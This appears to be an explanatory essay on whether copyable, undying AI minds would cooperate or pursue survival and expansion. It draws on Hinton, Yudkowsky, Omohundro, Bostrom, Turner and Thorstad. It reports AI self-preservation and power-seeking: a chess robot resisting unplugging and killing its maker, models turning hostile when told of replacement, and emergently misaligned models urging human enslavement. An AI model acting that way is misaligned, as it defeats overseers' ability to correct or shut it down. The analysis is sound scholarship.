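# Would artificial minds that can be copied and need not die cooperate, or only survive and expand?

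## What changes when a mind can be copied and need not die

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. The term covers future artificial intelligences that think and act on their own, as well as detailed simulations of particular human brains, which nobody yet knows how to build. The closest thing that exists today is the language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, though people disagree over whether to call it a mind. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI companies are making new beings, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answers that they are making interactive fiction. Much about how such systems treat one another does not depend on who is right, because an operator can copy the software exactly, restore it from a backup and run it a thousand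 times at once whether or not it has any experiences.

Some people expect minds that can be copied and need not die to cooperate closely, at least among copies. Others expect that such minds will only survive and expand, because they will lack empathy. They argue that humans evolved empathy because it helped them find mates, raise helpless children and live in tribes. A digital mind needs no mate, offspring or tribe, so it will not have evolved empathy.

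Those few lines contain five claims, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

1. Digital minds need no mates, offspring or tribe. This is a claim about technology, and one can check it by looking at how software runs and what it depends on.
2. Empathy arose in animals because of those needs. Here the evidence comes from evolutionary biology and from comparisons between species.
3. A mind without that history has no empathy. This follows only if evolution is the sole source of empathy. Language models learn from human writing, so tests of trained models matter here as much as biology does.
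4. A mind without empathy does not cooperate. Game theory and the biology of cooperation bear on this one, since both deal with creatures and strategies that feel nothing for each other.
5. Such a mind pursues survival and expansion. Lacking empathy is no reason to want anything in particular, so this claim needs support of its own, from reasoning about goals, from the theory of selection or from experiments.

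The claim that digital minds would lack empathy is also hard to reconcile with the claim that they would seek to survive. Fear of death evolved just as concern for a child did, so a digital mind that lacks that concern because it never evolved should lack the fear too. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American essay by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, uses the pessimists' premise to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that natural selection tied intelligence to survival in animals, but AI never went through natural selection, so its intelligence can serve whatever goal people set for it. This answers the pessimists' argument in its plain form, but it doesn't address the view, which several people hold, that a survival drive could come from something other than evolution.

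### Mortal and immortal computation

Talk of immortality in this debate comes largely from Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) credits Hinton with coining the term "mortal computation" in 2022, and he has contrasted mortal with immortal computation in lectures ever since.

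In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) presents the ability to copy a mind as a trade-off. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacture, but they all carry out the same instructions in the same way, so a model trained on one machine runs identically on another. An engineer could instead build low-power analog hardware that exploits the quirks of one particular device, roughly as a brain does. The weights that device learned would work only on that device, so its knowledge would be lost when it stopped working. A newer device could learn to imitate the older one's outputs, but Hinton calls this slow and painful.

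*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* defines a computation as immortal if one can specify it using a fixed set of reference operations, and mortal if one cannot. Programmers write software this way, using the operations in an instruction set, and any machine that performs those operations can run the program. "Immortal" therefore means something close to "portable", and describes which machines could run a program rather than how long anyone will run it.

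A language model's developer stores its weights as a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model by loading the weights onto chips and opening a session. Each session is an instance with its own task and its own context, which is the text it has read and written so far. The same weights can serve thousands of instances at once. A copy is a second file or a second instance with the same weights, and a second instance may have different memories and a different job. A backup of the weights restores the model but none of its conversations, so operators can restore a particular instance only if they also saved its context.

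Hinton emphasizes that copies can learn from each other. Thousands of identical agents can each study a different set of data and then average the changes to their weights, so that each gains from what the others studied. CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), the notice of a talk he gave in Cambridge, gives the same account. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he put it more strongly at a conference that same month, saying that whenever one copy learns something, all the others know it. This is true of copies that pool their weight changes during training, but not, by default, of a finished chatbot. Its instances share what was learned in training, but an instance in one conversation has no access to what a user tells another instance.

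### What still ends a digital mind

In the talk Brown describes, Hinton said that a digital intelligence does not die when its hardware fails, as long as someone finds another machine to run the same instructions.

A mind that can be copied still needs a machine to run on and an owner willing to run it. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, the writer Holden Karnofsky imagines a society of simulated humans who exist only while the owner of the server runs them. In his fairly optimistic version, the law requires each of them to start with a prepaid contract that lasts until at least a hundred years after the birth of the person they came from, and after that they work to pay for server time. Without such a law, he notes, whoever owned the server could run whatever they liked on it. This qualifies the first claim of the pessimistic argument, because a mind that doesn't need a mate, family or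 tribe would still depend on whoever controls the electricity and the chips.

Copying also makes a mind easy to replace. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that an operator can delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a fully developed mind of the newest edition, whereas humans need nine months to produce a baby. If the newer edition earns more on the same hardware, economic pressure favours frequent deletion. The population could then consist of psychologically mature minds that were created recently and will probably be deleted soon, even though they could last a very long time. Shulman and Bostrom add that the number of minds could grow exponentially until it hits some limit, and that competition might push wages down to the running costs of the newest minds, which would be too little to support older, less efficient ones.

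Retraining is harder to classify. It overwrites some or all of the weights, and the result may behave differently under the same name. If the old weights are archived, someone could run them again. If nobody ever does, whether the earlier mind has died, is asleep or has grown up depends on what one takes the mind to be.

### Wants, selection and the self

Hinton's remarks over three years seem consistent once one separates the motives AI starts with from those it could acquire. In the 2023 abstract he wrote that digital intelligences, being immortal and unevolved, should be less susceptible to religion and wars. Brown reports that in May 2023 he said AI lacks inborn motives such as staying alive, but that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon see the use of more control. According to a summary by Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, Hinton argued in his Romanes Lecture at Oxford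 in February 2024 that competing superintelligences would go through a survival of the fittest, which would reward the ones that grabbed the most resources. In May 2026, Lichtenberg reports, he traced human tribalism to competition between bands of chimps and said that the race between AI companies would probably also produce beings that are not nice to us.

The remark about control concerns what a single mind would want once it began to reason about its goals. The Romanes Lecture concerns what a population would look like after many rounds of competition. Selection can favor a trait without any desire behind it. A burr that clings to fur, for example, spreads further than one that doesn't. A population of AI systems might likewise fill up with types that are hard to remove, even if none of them cares about being removed. A single system might also care a great deal about staying on and leave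 no successors. We therefore learn little about selection from evidence about an individual's reasoning, or about an individual's reasoning from evidence about selection.

Both halves have critics. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Hinton says that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will work out that it must survive to reach the goals people gave it. In the same article, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo says that concern for survival comes from having a precarious body that falls apart unless it keeps maintaining itself. On his view, portability removes what makes an organism care, since nothing a chatbot writes affects whether its weights hold together. Di Paolo has a point about caring for survival as such, but Hinton's claim requires only that a system act to avoid shutdown as a step in some task, which it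 could do without caring. On selection, *The Selfish Machine* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that evolution will favour systems that put their own survival first unless people program them correctly. The paper replies that people who deliberately choose which systems to keep need not end up with selfish ones, though it accepts the danger if AIs ever reproduce without supervision.

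It is also unclear what "its own survival" means for an AI. For a human, it means the survival of one body. *The Pando Problem*, named after a grove of aspens that grows from a single root system, observes that talk of an AI preserving its goals assumes an individual that preserves them, an assumption that comes from human experience. *The Artificial Self* lists six things that an AI might take itself to be: the weights, the character it plays, the single conversation, the model together with its tools and memory, the succession of related models, or all the running instances as a collective. Self-preservation would mean something different in each case. A system that identified with its weights might resist any change to them. One that identified with a character might not mind losing the weights, and might instead try to get its transcripts into the next model's training data. One that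 identified with the collective might sacrifice individual instances.

*The Artificial Self* also reports experiments in which telling a model to adopt one of these identities shifted its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. Researchers have provoked some of the most dramatic hostile behaviour on record by telling a model that a successor would replace its weights, which threatens the model only under some of these identities. But if a line of instruction can so easily change what a model counts as itself, present models probably have no settled view of what they are, and their behaviour in one test is weak evidence of how a more stable system would behave.

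Whether copies are rivals also depends on their goals. If two copies both have the goal "that I survive" and there is hardware for only one, they are rivals, because each means itself. If both want a certain forest to stand, either can give way to the other and lose nothing. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. In Karnofsky's scenario, the copies start out alike, become different with experience, and owe their originals nothing.

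Whether an artificial mind will cooperate depends on whether its partners are its own copies, AI systems of other makes, or humans. Cooperation with one of these groups is little evidence that it will cooperate with the others. In Hinton's example of chimps, the same competition made them fiercely loyal within their band and nasty to everyone outside it. Copies could likewise cooperate perfectly with each other and still treat humans and other AI systems very badly.

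Cooperation with humans faces a further obstacle. *The Artificial Self* points out that a user can roll a conversation back and try again, using what they learned from the first attempt on an instance that doesn't remember it. An AI in that position has little reason to trust a deal, and the human has no obvious way to hold it to a promise. The same access to the AI might eventually help, since people who can inspect its internal workings may be able to verify its intentions in a way they can't with a human negotiator.

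### Four tools

Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent has for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it has because they help with something else. Someone who wants to hear a concert in another city also wants a train ticket, but if the concert is cancelled, she no longer needs the ticket. Survival can be either kind of goal. A mind that wants to keep running only to finish a job has no reason to object to being switched off once the job is done, or once a copy can do it equally well.

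Darwinian selection needs three conditions: the members of a population vary, they pass on their variations, and the variations affect how many successors they leave. Chain letters meet all three. People who copied them by hand sometimes changed a phrase, and the next person copied the change. Versions that threatened bad luck to anyone who broke the chain were copied more often than polite ones, so threats became common over time, even though the letters had no goals. Exact copying adds no new variation, and without new variation selection eventually has no differences left to act on.

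Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, states when selection favours helping another at a cost to oneself:

$$rb > c$$

Here $c$ is the number of expected offspring the helper loses, and $b$ is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, $r$, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random competitor to carry the same heritable trait. The inequality has no term for feelings. If an alarm call loses the caller one expected offspring and saves three for the animal that hears it, then for a full sibling, with $r$ of 1/2, $rb$ is 1.5 and selection favours the call. For a cousin, with $r$ of 1/8, $rb$ is 0.375 and selection favours silence. For exact copies among unlike rivals, $r$ approaches 1.

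The prisoner's dilemma, finally, is a game in which two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. These are the usual payoffs in points:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So two players who each care only about their own points get 1 each, when they could have had 3. Repeated play can change this, because each player can respond in later rounds to what the other did.

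A change in what the players care about can also make cooperation the better choice. Suppose A counts B's points as fully as its own. If B cooperates, cooperating is then worth 6 to A and defecting is worth 5. If B defects, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 2. A therefore does better by cooperating whatever B does. Empathy could lead A to count points this way, but so could a final goal that both players share, if every point serves that goal equally no matter who holds it.

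## The argument that minds without mates, parents or kin need no empathy

Empathy can lead one player in a game to count another's points as its own. In his January 2009 essay *Sympathetic Minds*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why he would not expect an artificial mind to have empathy.

Yudkowsky divides what most people call empathy into empathy and sympathy. A brain is too complicated to understand the way we understand a car, by watching the parts and building up a theory, but we can predict what other people will do by putting our own similar brain into a similar state and seeing what it does next. He calls this empathy. He uses "sympathy" for the further step of smiling when someone else smiles and hurting when they hurt. Other writers in this debate usually call that "empathy", so in their terms he claims that an AI could understand people very well and still have no empathy.

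Yudkowsky guesses that the further step began with mothers. A mother who winces when her child winces will help with hunger, cold and injury without needing a separate urge for each. Mothers might instead have evolved an abstract desire for their relatives to get what they want, but that would have required a built-in definition of wanting, and the machinery for mirroring already existed. The next step was sympathy for allies. Vampire bats do each other the narrow favour of sharing blood, while a person who is pleased whenever a friend is pleased collects favours of every kind. He thinks the most formidable human is usually the one with the most friends to call on.

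An AI could instead set aside some memory and model a person there, using whatever algorithms suit the job, without ever putting itself into a similar state. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that wants only paperclips and is still too weak to do without people. It would work out what makes people well disposed towards it and do that, including smiling. He suggests that it would see humans the way we would see a machine with levers, some of which release coins while others fire a bullet.

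Yudkowsky writes that unsympathetic aliens might keep treaties for fear of reprisal, and might even cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. He rules out friendship, and adds that they would treat their own kind no differently. Two copies of the paperclip agent would therefore feel nothing for each other, but they would have no reason to be rivals, just like the copies that both want a forest to stand. So even if he is right about empathy, the pessimists can't infer from a lack of empathy that such minds wouldn't cooperate.

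### Parents, carers and kin

Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal proposed in *Empathy: Its Ultimate and Proximate Bases* (2002) that when an animal attends to another's state, its own brain and body partly enter that state. They linked this response to group living and above all to parental care, since a mammal mother who responds to her infant's distress leaves more surviving young.

In *Mothers and Others* (2009), the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy tried to explain why humans empathise more than other apes. A chimpanzee mother carries her infant for months and lets almost nobody else hold it. Hrdy argued that human mothers could not raise their slow-growing children alone and relied on grandmothers, fathers and older siblings. An infant with several possible carers does better if it can tell who is willing to help and win them over. On her account, selection therefore favoured children who took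 an interest in what other people felt.

Hamilton's rule explains how natural selection could favor helping others, because most of those who received the help were kin. Yet people also cry over characters in novels and try to rescue stranded whales. Yudkowsky himself suspects that human sympathy is on by default and that people have to switch it off for their enemies. So knowing why a trait evolved evidently doesn't help much in predicting where it will operate later.

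How a trait evolved is a poor guide to whether something else could produce it. Birds evolved flight under pressures that aircraft never faced, yet aircraft fly. The absence of parents and kin removes one reason to expect empathy in an AI, and perhaps the best reason we had. But to conclude that an AI has no empathy, we would also have to check that nothing else in the way people built it produces empathy.

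### Sex, and what digital minds have in its place

The lack of mates is the pessimists' weakest reason for thinking that artificial minds need no empathy. Many oysters release eggs and sperm into the water and never meet their partners, so a species can reproduce sexually without any social life. In every sexual species, though, sex recombines genes, putting parts of two genomes together in one offspring.

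Biologists have long found it odd that sex is so common. *Digital Sex* (Misevic 2006), a dissertation on evolving computer programs, describes the twofold cost of sex. Suppose every mother has two surviving young. An asexual female has two daughters, so her line doubles every generation. A sexual female has on average one daughter and one son, and since sons bear no young, a sexual population only replaces itself.

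Some benefit must make up for this. One may be protection from Muller's ratchet. In a small asexual population, the last individuals without harmful mutations may die by chance, and after that nobody can easily have a mutation-free child. With sex, two parents with different harmful mutations can have a child with neither. Recombination may also help by separating good mutations from bad ones near them. Biologists have not settled how much each benefit matters, and Whitlock, Peck and colleagues (2016) still call the nature of the benefits controversial in *An Evolving Genetic Architecture Interacts with Hill–Robertson Interference*.

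Misevic could test such ideas on software organisms in a system called Avida. These short programs copy themselves one instruction at a time, with occasional errors, and run faster if they evolve the ability to perform certain logic operations. He added an instruction for sex, which holds a newly copied genome in a "birth chamber" until a second one arrives. The two then swap a stretch of code, and both enter the population at random places.

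Misevic, Charles Ofria and Richard Lenski ran 100 sexual and 100 asexual populations of up to 3,600 programs each for more than 10,000 generations. The ancestors differed only in how they divided. In the sexual populations, the instructions for each task ended up closer together (0.82 against 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1) and more separate from the instructions for other tasks (0.84 against 0.77). A single mutation also did less damage on average. The sexual populations were fitter too, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers left out populations whose genomes had doubled in length, or prevented doubling.

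In another experiment, Misevic let programs mutate between sexual and asexual reproduction, so that the two competed directly. Sex did well only where the environment changed quickly and the rewards for adapting were large. In the most favourable setting, about 65% of populations ended up mostly sexual, while asexual programs prevailed wherever change was slow. The test was easy on sexual reproduction, because both offspring of each pairing joined the population, which removed the twofold cost of sex. The programs also met at random, could not choose mates and did nothing for their young, so any benefit they got from sex did not depend on courtship or parental care.

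Language models have a substitute for sex in merging, which combines the weights of two trained models into a third. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a version that breeds models over many generations. Both parents start from the same base model, with weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$, and further training changes them by $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. The child gets a mixture of the changes:

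$$\theta_{\text{child}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{\omega_1}{\omega_1+\omega_2}\,\tau_1 + \frac{\omega_2}{\omega_1+\omega_2}\,\tau_2$$

The mixing proportions $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are random numbers. If a weight is 1.0 in the base, 1.4 in the first parent and 0.8 in the second, an equal mixture gives the child 1.1.

Model merging can include a form of mate choice. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) pick the first parent for its overall score and the second by an "attraction score", which adds up how much better a candidate does on the examples where the first parent does badly, with extra weight for examples that few other models handle well. Choosing partners this way helped throughout when they merged image classifiers that had each learned different digits, but made little difference when they evolved classifiers from random weights.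 The attraction score is a sum over test examples, and nothing in the procedure requires a model to care about its partner.

In the preprint *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026), a biologist at Imperial College London, asks when merging AI models is useful. He trained small language models to specialise in different kinds of puzzle and merged them. On easy tasks, the merged models got 65% of answers right, against 59% for the best specialist. On hard tasks, plain averaging only equalled the best specialist, at 41%, because it weakened each skill. Keeping the specialists intact and sending each question to the right one raised the score to 50%.

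He then followed three lineages for six generations, with each lineage learning a new skill every generation. When lineages had to merge with one another every generation, their accuracy fell from 65% to 27%. Those that never merged reached 80%, as did a single model that learned all six skills. Lineages that merged only when the child beat its parent learned faster at first and finished at 79%. In separate tests on pairs of models, merging failed when the two had learned contradictory ways of answering the same kind of question, but long separate training on different tasks did no harm. The models were small and there were often only three training runs per condition, so the numbers could shift. Still, the results make sense because a model's child, unlike a biological one, starts with everything its parent learned, and an operator can teach it more, so it has less need of a second parent.

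The pessimists are therefore right that digital minds don't need mates, although they can use something similar. But neither the programs in Avida nor the merged models needed any feeling for their partners, so the lack of mates is little reason to expect a lack of empathy. The argument has to depend on children and allies instead.

### The same argument against a wish to dominate

In a Scientific American essay, Zador and LeCun apply the reasoning about evolution to ambition. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but do not make it want to fight. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over access to mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun take this as evidence that seeking dominance is linked more to testosterone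 than to intelligence.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues along similar lines in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, where he blames fear of a robot uprising on a confused idea of intelligence. He defines intelligence as skill at reaching goals, which is separate from wanting something. Human intelligence comes with a desire to beat rivals because natural selection is competitive and our ancestors gained from winning. A designed mind need not have the same desire.

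The argument that an AI would lack ambition has the same gap as the argument that it would lack empathy, since an AI without one cause of a trait may have another. Anyone who accepts both arguments should expect an AI that is neither kind nor ambitious, like a calculator.

The pessimists might answer that staying in operation helps with nearly any task, while being moved by someone's pain does not. But this compares a behaviour with a feeling. Just as an AI could avoid shutdown without caring about survival, it could cooperate without empathy if cooperating helped with its task. The elephant evidence also doesn't bear on behaviour that an AI adopts because it helps with a task. An animal that seeks rank wants something from other animals, whereas an AI with no interest in rank could take control of a great many computers because it needed them for its task.

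### What models may learn from human writing

Yudkowsky had in mind an agent written from scratch around a goal, whereas developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of which people wrote for other people. To predict a letter of condolence, the model has to learn something about grief and what comforts the bereaved. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings that favour helpful answers. Human empathy shaped the text and shapes many of the ratings, so the model could acquire empathy from them without having had parents or kin.

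It is hard to tell whether a model acquires the disposition this way or only imitates it. Kind words are weak evidence, since Yudkowsky's paperclip agent would produce them too. Better evidence would be that the model's internal representation of someone's distress changes what it does when helping means giving something up and brings no reward. Researchers could test this by finding that representation, weakening it and checking whether the model stops helping but still understands the situation. A positive result would not show whether the model feels anything, but cooperation does not depend on that.

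Language models also give a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's picture of a mind that keeps its models of people separate from itself. The same weights predict what a frightened or generous person would write and produce the assistant's own replies, and nobody has built in a separation between the two. What the network learned about generous people can therefore affect how the assistant behaves, which resembles human mirroring more than his separate simulation does.

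Human writing also contains spiteful people. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) took a model that normally behaved well and trained it further to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and wrote that AI should enslave humans. Narrow training was enough to bring out a very different character. If models can pick up care from human writing, they can also pick up fear of death and a taste for power. The objection from training therefore counts against Zador and LeCun as much as against the pessimists. It is also uncertain whom a model would care about, since some models have acted to protect other models rather than people.

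What models inherit from human text may also weaken over time. Gilestro notes that models increasingly learn from the output of other models. In documented cases, such output made up over 98% of the data developers used for alignment, the training meant to make models behave as intended. In his idealised simulation, rare traits disappear first when each generation learns only from the last. Ten real examples per generation preserve 95% of the overall variety, however much other data there is, but preserving a trait that appears in one real example in ten thousand takes about ten thousand real examples. If this carries over to social dispositions, ordinary politeness should survive easily, but a rarer response, such as helping an enemy, could vanish unless developers test for it or keep supplying human examples.

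Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, worries about a different kind of system, one that learns through rewards roughly as a brain does. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he separates the parts of the brain that learn during life from an older, largely innate part that supplies the rewards. He argues that human kindness depends on particular circuits in the innate part. A programmer who copied only the learning parts and rewarded them for making money would get something like a very capable sociopath. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to learn how the circuits behind human social instincts work, so that someone could build an equivalent. He largely agrees with Yudkowsky that this type of AI would lack empathy by default, but he treats that as an engineering problem.

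### Hinton's "maternal instincts"

In August 2025 Hinton proposed building one such instinct into AI. Fortune (2025) reports that he told a conference AI should have a "maternal instinct", with humans in the role of the baby. A later Fortune article gives his reasoning. He expects a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, to have a strong desire to survive and gain control, so he thinks plans that depend on humans staying in charge will fail. He chose mothers and babies as his model because a mother lets a less capable being influence her.

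LeCun called this a simplified version of his own plan, according to The Decoder. He wants to build AI systems that can act only towards goals people give them, within guardrails that include subservience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not running people over. These guardrails would be the machine's equivalent of an animal's instincts. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2019, since a mind with no instincts of its own has no kind ones either, so somebody has to build them in. But a rule against running people over is much easier to specify than empathy, and Hinton expects a superintelligence to escape subservience.

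Other critics object to motherhood as a model for AI. TechCentral.ie cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who says that human maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. On this view, machines can at best simulate caring, with no guarantee that they will keep doing so once incentives change. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* doubts that there is a maternal instinct to copy, though it grants that Hinton also mentioned the social pressure on mothers. The Digital Speaker's *The Godfather of AI Says Obedience Won't Save Us* reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called instead for AI that protects people's dignity and agency, which is hard to reconcile with treating them as infants.

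Thagard's point about chemistry shows that an AI could not care in the way a mammal does, but some other mechanism might do the same job. His worry about incentives is more serious, and also applies to human mothers. In *Mother Nature* (1999), Hrdy collected evidence that mothers in many societies abandoned or even killed newborns when food or help was short. Mothers also favour their own young. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping one's own offspring even when this harms someone else's, and a mother bear is most dangerous to strangers when her cubs are nearby. An AI with a faithful copy of the instinct might protect whichever people it took for its children, even if this harmed everyone else, and might stop when conditions became bad enough.

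## The argument that almost any goal leads to self-preservation and expansion

Hinton expects a superintelligence to want to survive and gain control even if nobody builds those wants into it. The reasoning dates back to 2008, when Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will develop certain "drives" unless their designers take care to prevent them. His argument doesn't rely on evolution, fear or ambition.

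Omohundro's best-known example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so if it can foresee someone unplugging it, it has a reason to stop them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he says that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands this, though adults at some of his lectures stood up and screamed at him.

### The chess robot

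Omohundro set out the argument in a talk in March 2008, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal and whatever kind of program it runs. Once such a system is powerful enough, it can change its own software. A better algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so the robot has a strong reason to improve itself. But a change that accidentally altered its goal would also affect every later game, so it first needs to understand how it works and exactly what its goal is.

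Omohundro then argues that a self-improving system will come to behave like the rational agent of economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep paying to travel in a circle, and others can exploit this by selling it the tickets. An agent with consistent preferences and beliefs avoids such losses. Economists describe it as maximizing expected utility, which means it gives every outcome a number, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and takes the action with the highest total. Market competition and natural selection create pressure to fix only the inconsistencies that rivals already exploit, but an AI that can inspect its own program could look for all of them.

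The drives follow from this. If someone tried to make the robot value checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess, which is bad by its present goal. It would resist being unplugged for the same reason. It would also want more computing power for its calculations and more money for chess books and tutors. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that if the robot believed its maker would keep trying to unplug it, it would want to stop him permanently, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. He compares it to "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

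The pessimists therefore have a separate argument that digital minds would pursue survival and expansion. A lack of empathy matters to this argument only because a robot that cared about its maker would have a reason not to kill him.

### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) put the argument in a more general form. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a brilliant AI could want nothing except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

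Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, becoming smarter, better technology and more resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns, for example, because not filing causes trouble that would interfere with much else they want, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to file them.

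Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to an agent whose goal extends into the future and who could help achieve it by surviving. An AI whose only goal is to answer the current question well has much less reason to keep existing afterwards.

Whether an AI would seek more resources depends on how hard they are to get. Bostrom's case for expansion is strongest for an AI that has no serious rivals and can build space probes that copy themselves. It could colonize much of the observable universe by building one successful probe, so expansion would be worthwhile even if the extra matter were only slightly useful. He thinks a very modest goal might not prevent this. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use more resources to check the count again and again. It would carry on as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do, so even a small preference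 for leaving things alone would eventually stop it. Bostrom also accepts that an AI without easy ways to expand might not bother, and that other powerful AIs complicate the argument in ways that nobody fully understands.

### What an AI would preserve if it could duplicate itself

Bostrom thinks that keeping one's final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. Survival tends to seem more fundamental to humans because it is usually one of our final goals. Software agents can switch bodies or make exact duplicates of themselves, so he says preserving a particular implementation need not matter much to them. They might also swap memories and download skills from each other. It could then make more sense to identify them by their final goals than by their bodies or memories, and an agent would survive in the sense that matters as long as those goals were preserved.

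This makes a large difference to the chess robot. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* bases self-preservation on the premise that an advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals. An exact duplicate on an equally good machine could achieve them equally well, so either could give way to the other, like the copies that both want a forest to stand. If one has a faster machine, the other has a reason to give way. An AI that reasoned like this might let people delete thousands of its instances without objecting. But it would have a strong reason to resist the deletion of the last copy, or any retraining that slightly changed what every copy wanted.

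Omohundro agrees that copies protect an AI, and he expects it to spread them over different places so that losing any one matters less. But he thinks each copy will usually still want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. Such doubts have little basis just after an exact copy is made, but they become more reasonable as the copies gather different experiences, or if someone might have retrained one of them. A copy's willingness to give way would therefore depend partly on what it could verify about the others.

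Whether copies would help a robot reach its goal also depends on whether the goal is about the robot itself. If the robot wants programs like itself to win as many games as possible, a thousand copies could win about a thousand times as many as one. If it wants to win the games itself, the copies are rivals. A designer might never notice which goal the robot had, because a single robot would behave the same way with either.

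### Counting goals

Omohundro and Bostrom make this argument informally. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour keeping one's options open in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The philosopher David Thorstad explains and criticizes their theorem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

The basic idea needs only four outcomes. An agent can shut down, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and then choose between B, C and D. It knows where each action leads and always goes for the outcome it ranks highest. There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes without ties. A comes first in 6 of them, and B, C or D comes first in the other 18. If every ranking is equally likely, the probability that the agent stays on is

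$$P(\text{stays on}) = \frac{18}{24} = \frac{3}{4}$$

If staying on kept 99 outcomes open, the probability would be 99/100. In all these cases, the agent stays on because the outcome it likes best is usually one it can't reach after shutting down, not because it values staying on for its own sake.

In the theorem, an agent moves through a finite set of states and gets a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle it in every possible way. Suppose one action leads to a region that has all the options of a second region, under different labels, and perhaps more. They proved that at least as many of the shuffled assignments favour the first region as favour the second.

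This result concerns perfect optimizers whose goals consist entirely of rewards for states, and it treats shutdown as a single state that the agent never leaves. It only counts reward assignments, so getting a probability, like the three quarters above, requires assuming that the shuffled assignments are equally likely.

The example also changes if a second copy with the same goal keeps running, because that copy can still reach B, C and D after the first shuts down. Counting rankings then gives no reason to expect the first copy to resist shutdown, unless two copies could achieve more than one.

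Thorstad objects to how the argument counts outcomes. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has nine states and staying awake still offers three. A dream state then comes first in three quarters of the rankings, so the same reasoning predicts that most agents will enter Dreamland. If that prediction is right, designers could solve the shutdown problem by building Dreamland. If it is wrong because any sensible agent would see that the dream states are much the same, then we can't predict behaviour by counting states, and the prediction about shutdown loses its support too.

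A defender could answer that B, C and D differ in ways that matter to an agent with a job to do, while nine ways of counting sheep do not. This is plausible, but it relies on knowing something about what the agent wants, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed not to require that.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could hold the reverse values, but his upbringing made him very unlikely to. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, many more of the possible rankings put a crime first, but he is no more likely to commit one. Training might likewise make some goals far more probable than others.

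Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) tried to take training into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any of the reward functions that fit its training, and then put it in a situation it never met in training. The training data don't determine the rewards in that situation, so for every function that favours shutdown they can find others that favour staying on. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad replies that people who have learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one. Trained networks also learn general features that carry over to new cases, imperfectly but much better than Krakovna and Kramár's assumption allows.

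### What follows if goals really are random

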